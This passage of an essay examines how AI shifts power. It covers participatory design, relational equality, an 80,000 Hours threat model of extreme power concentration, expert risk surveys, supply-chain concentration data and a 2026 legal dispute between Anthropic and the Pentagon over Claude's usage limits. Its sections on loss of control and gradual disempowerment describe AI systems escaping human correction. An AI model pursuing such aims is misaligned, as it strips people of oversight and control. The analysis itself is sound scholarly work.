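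Kalluri's proposal that affected people should help shape AI projects raises a more practical problem. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this would overlap with existing government, use up resources in ways that cause further injustices, and be the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted it. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI*, he thinks participation needs a justification, such as the presence of coercion, because it is slow and expensive and can produce worse-informed decisions. Himmelreich holds that AI adds no new coercion, because it is coercive only where institutions such as courts were already coercive.

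Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. This is a very broad use of "coerce", since nobody can opt out of barcodes either, and few people would demand a say in their design. A better reply is that Kalluri's worry is most serious in courts and police forces, whose existing coercion already calls for democratic control. Himmelreich seems to accept this, since he wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. His objections are therefore much stronger against Kalluri's remedy than against asking who holds power.

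In interviews for *Going public* (2023), staff at commercial AI labs said that participation took too much time and money, and many said their colleagues lacked the skills for it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) answers that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and that residents can set the objectives and acceptable risks while experts handle the technical settings. But it concedes that organised interests can capture the process.

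Companies can also use a consultation to make a decision they have already taken look legitimate. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that participatory exercises run by private companies cannot stand in for democratic politics. Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest checking whether participants can refuse the system altogether, an option designers often leave out. A consultation about where to put cameras shifts little power if nobody can reject them. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against democratizing AI but accept that it may have drawbacks.

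### Relational equality

Relational equality is the view that justice depends on how people stand to one another as well as on what each person receives. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote in 1999 that egalitarians should aim "to create a community in which people stand in relations of equality". This view gives a reason to care about both fairness and power. An employer fails to treat applicants as equals if it holds southerners to a higher standard, or if it can reject anyone on grounds that nobody may question.

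Fish and Stark use a model of a job market to show how fairness metrics can miss this second kind of wrong. A firm offers a candidate low wages because it expects other firms to do the same. The other firms think likewise, so the expectation keeps coming true. The firm needn't dislike the candidate, who may be as skilled as people on better pay. Fish and Stark show that the leading definitions of fairness do not rule this out, partly because a firm can satisfy them by treating everyone equally badly. The firm has power over the candidate because the candidate has no better offer to take.

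The same view offers a different argument for participation. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers should listen to the people a system affects because this is part of treating them as equals, whether or not it improves the system. They cite a 2019 experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Letting participants try out and discuss other divisions made them think the algorithm fairer, even though 80% of the groups kept the original division. Explaining the algorithm did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may simply have discovered that no better division was available. People can also feel fairly treated when they are not, and a company could offer them a discussion just to produce that feeling.

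Relational equality lacks some of what makes fairness metrics useful in court. Fish and Stark concede that it is hard to express mathematically, and they define only its most blatant violations. Relational equality can also conflict with people's welfare. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a just procedure can sometimes matter more than the best outcome, but a patient with a tumour might well prefer a more accurate scan to a say in how the hospital chooses its scans.

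## Power concentration as an AI safety concern

People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, have mostly worried that AI systems will not do what their operators want. Some now also worry that if a handful of people controlled very capable and perfectly obedient AI, they could gain more power than any government or company has today.

This argument closely resembles Kalluri's. The retrained police cameras passed their fairness test and still increased the power of the police. Likewise, an AI could pass every test of obedience and still increase the power of whoever gives it orders. The resemblance is not evidence that the commentary influenced AI safety. Kalluri received a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, but a grant to a student is weak evidence of influence in either direction.

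### How AI could concentrate power

According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, large undertakings currently require many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to keep these people reasonably willing to cooperate, because workers can strike, officials can stall and soldiers can refuse to fire. If AI systems did these jobs, people would lose that leverage.

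Workers replaced by AI would lose income, because the money that now pays their wages would go to the far smaller number of people who own the AI and the machines it runs on. Even a selfish government now has some reason to keep its people healthy and educated, since they do the work and pay the taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to do so, like some governments that depend on oil revenue today.

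Finally, some people would have better AI than others. Companies already use models they have not released. If AI took over AI research, the leading developer's systems could build better systems, which would build better ones still, and its rivals might never catch up.

This last step is the least certain. 80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback loop might never start or might lose momentum, and that competition could leave many groups with equally good AI. But the argument about labour does not depend on one company pulling far ahead. If ten AI companies competed fiercely, their profits might shrink, but the gains would go to the owners of chip makers or of businesses that use AI. Taxes or wider share ownership could spread the gains, provided voters still had enough influence to demand them.

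80,000 Hours describes three general routes from this position to extreme political power. A small group could use AI to seize control of existing institutions. It could become rich enough to sway or ignore them. Or most people could lose the ability to understand what was happening and to organise in their own interests. Each route would make the others easier.

Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and even the most powerful government does not make all the world's important decisions. This history is somewhat reassuring, but it is a much weaker guide to a society whose rulers don't need the cooperation of a great many people, as all past rulers did.

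### Different victims and different remedies

80,000 Hours calls today's concentration of power "a problem in its own right", noting that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Still, it considers the present a fairly good starting point, because no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. It fears the political disempowerment of almost everyone, while Kalluri is concerned with people whom the present order already harms. Freezing today's distribution of power would prevent the catastrophe that 80,000 Hours describes but would not help the people Kalluri has in mind.

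The remedies also differ. Kalluri wants to move power to the communities that AI affects, while 80,000 Hours mostly wants checks on whoever holds it. Its more promising ideas include better security inside AI companies and audits to detect whether someone has trained a system to serve their private interests. An audit could confirm that the police cameras followed the force's official rules and nobody's secret ones, but residents would still have no say over the official rules. If residents did write the rules, they would need an auditor to check whether the software followed them.

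Some dangers do not involve any person gaining power. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue aims that no human chose, and people cannot correct them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes this failure from human misuse, in which the AI may work exactly as its user intends. It also describes permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it, even if people still live comfortably.

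People could lose power to AI systems gradually. For example, every ministry in a country might let AI plan its budget because the AI plans better than the staff. After twenty years, the ministries might have nobody who can tell a good plan from a bad one or run the country without the system. This could happen without any minister or company gaining anything. Someone who asked which people were gaining power would find nobody and might conclude that all was well. Asking how AI shifts power, as Kalluri proposes, would reveal the problem only if AI systems count as possible holders of power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not enough for this outcome, because people may keep the right to overrule a system and the means to replace it. They do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

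Preventing loss of control can even require more concentration. If rival developers skip safety tests to stay ahead of one another, a developer with no rivals could be more careful, but nobody would keep it in check. 80,000 Hours lists the possibility that concentration would reduce other AI risks among the main arguments against its own view. Someone who judged AI only by how it shifts power would see the danger of having one developer but overlook the possible safety benefit.

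### The charge that AI safety gathers power

Critics in AI ethics have asked how AI safety itself shifts power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed four contributors to a journal's special issue on the subject. One of them, Jacob Metcalf, said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. He asked how many other views of AI this was crowding out. Shazeda Ahmed, who had studied the AI safety community, described it as insular and very effective at influencing the media and policy.

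Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the wider movement and worked on AI safety, argued that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all grew out of the same set of beliefs about superhuman AI, and that profit explains at most half of why they exist. If that is right, people who warned about the dangers of powerful AI also helped create the companies that are now gaining power from it. That would be more troubling than the spending on fellowships, which doesn't show what the fellows advised or whether anyone listened. Torres also thinks almost nobody would be talking about human-level AI without these beliefs. This is harder to accept, since technology companies had strong commercial reasons to build more capable systems anyway.

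Some people in AI safety accept much of the charge that their community seeks power. They acknowledge that it raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems and argues for keeping some research and models private. They reply that nobody can achieve much without some power and that good motives can lead to all of these actions. But outsiders cannot inspect motives, and people who wanted power for its own sake would do many of the same things. The best answer to the charge is to support rules that would bind the community's allies, including companies whose founders talk a great deal about safety, as tightly as its opponents.

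### Spreading dangerous capabilities

Publishing the best AI would be the simplest way to stop a few companies from controlling it. AI safety researchers usually object that anyone could then use it, including people who want to make weapons or break into hospital computers, and that nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

Experts seem to take both dangers about equally seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the severity of each risk they knew about on a scale of 1 to 5 and estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion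 in losses.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |

These differences are too small to rank the risks. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization under business as usual runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes both of the other estimates. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

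The study's definition of power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18% is not an estimate of the outcome that 80,000 Hours fears. For example, a monopoly could cost the public $100 billion while leaving elections intact. The figures are also averages of opinion about events with no track record.

Keeping dangerous AI private is risky because the few people who have it may misuse it. A better reply to the safety argument is that people can share control of an AI system without sharing copies of it. Residents could help decide what a police force may do with its cameras without getting access to the footage, just as voters influence nuclear policy without owning warheads. Kalluri's call for affected people to shape AI projects is a call for this kind of control, so the objection about dangerous capabilities does not refute it. The proposal still needs institutions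 that can exercise the control well.

Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Metcalf, gave another reply in Hendrix's interview. She said engineers should build tools for particular problems, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can understand and control such tools more easily. A tool that only reads scans would also be of little use to a cybercriminal. But building specialized tools does not help much with the general-purpose systems companies have already built, and one company's restraint would not stop the others.

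The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged that AI users and the affected public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but that developers and governments had most of the responsibility for reducing them. One expert warned that giving responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". The warning is fair when a company wants a residents' panel to take the blame for its product, but it doesn't justify denying residents a say.

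### How concentrated the industry is

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues mapped the connections between organisations that build, supply, fund and use AI. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. The coefficient is the average gap between the shares of two members picked at random (the same member can be picked twice), divided by twice the average share. For example, if four companies have 1, 1, 1 and 7 business ties, the average gap is 2.25 and the average number of ties is 2.5, so the Gini coefficient is 2.25 divided by 5, or 0.45.

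Cen and colleagues found an overall coefficient of 0.835 for ties between companies. It was 0.881 in computing power and hardware, 0.873 in AI models, and lowest in data, at 0.764. In both hardware and models, the best-connected tenth of companies had about 85% of the ties.

These are shares of business ties, not of a market, so a small partnership counts as much as a chip order worth billions. Cen and colleagues think counting revenue would probably show even more concentration, but their method also exaggerates it. They searched the web for news about 36 leading developers of AI models and used a language model to extract the ties from more than 13,000 documents. A search for OpenAI's deals finds OpenAI repeatedly, while a small company that signed one of those deals may appear only once, however many other customers it has. The extraction seems reliable. The team checked 50 ties by hand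 and found 45 correct in every detail, and the sources for four of the other five could no longer be checked.

The study also concludes that concentration is rising, but not all of its measures support this. The Gini coefficient fell in 2023 and has since tended to rise. However, the paper reports that the number of equally sized companies that would give the same level of concentration has risen too, which would mean *less* concentration. Both measures can rise at once if hundreds of small companies join an industry, because they increase inequality across the whole group even if the leaders' share shrinks.

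Power has spread among developers of AI models that anyone can download. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. By 2025, developers outside the top 20 accounted for more than half, even when the team credited each adapted model to the developer of the original. They also saw signs of a new consolidation around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But the download counts exclude models that companies keep to themselves, and people who download a large model still need chips to run it, so control of hardware can remain tight even as access to models widens.

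### The Anthropic dispute

Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations by whether they mainly supply others or depend on them. For AI models, the US military was the most dependent organisation in the ranking, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was among the leading suppliers. From this ranking, one might expect Anthropic to have had the stronger position in its dispute with the military in early 2026.

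According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In March his department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which had never happened to an American company before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

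Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that one supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation.

The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on Anthropic's power over its own product. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation. The majority held that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. It rejected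 the claim that the department had punished Anthropic for its opinions, finding that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

The ruling increases the state's power over companies. Anthropic, which has asked the full court to rehear the case, argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's best defence is that any customer may refuse to buy a product on terms it dislikes. That justifies the department's decision to drop Claude, but not Hegseth's announcement, which also covered contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic.

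If Anthropic had got its way, a private company would have kept a veto over some of what an elected government's armed forces do. Lazar's complaint that Apple and Google made a decision that belonged to public authorities seems to apply here too. But health officials had no alternative to Apple and Google when they needed tracing apps to work on people's phones, so the complaint applies less strongly if the military can buy a comparable model elsewhere. The fewer companies that can supply such models, the closer one company's refusal comes to a veto.

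Anthropic's limits would have protected Americans from mass surveillance, which many of them would fear, but did not protect people in other countries from it. Americans had no part in setting the limits and could not have stopped the company from removing them. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A rule of "any lawful use" leaves the limits to legislators, whom American voters can remove, but it protects people only if the law already forbids the abuses that AI makes possible.

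Claude's built-in restrictions are also relevant to the fear that AI will replace soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. An AI that refuses some orders would preserve part of that safeguard. But soldiers refuse individually and for their own reasons, while one company's training decisions shape what every copy of its model refuses. Someone worried about concentrated power could therefore want military AI to refuse unlawful orders but object to either the supplier or the Secretary of War deciding which orders it refuses.
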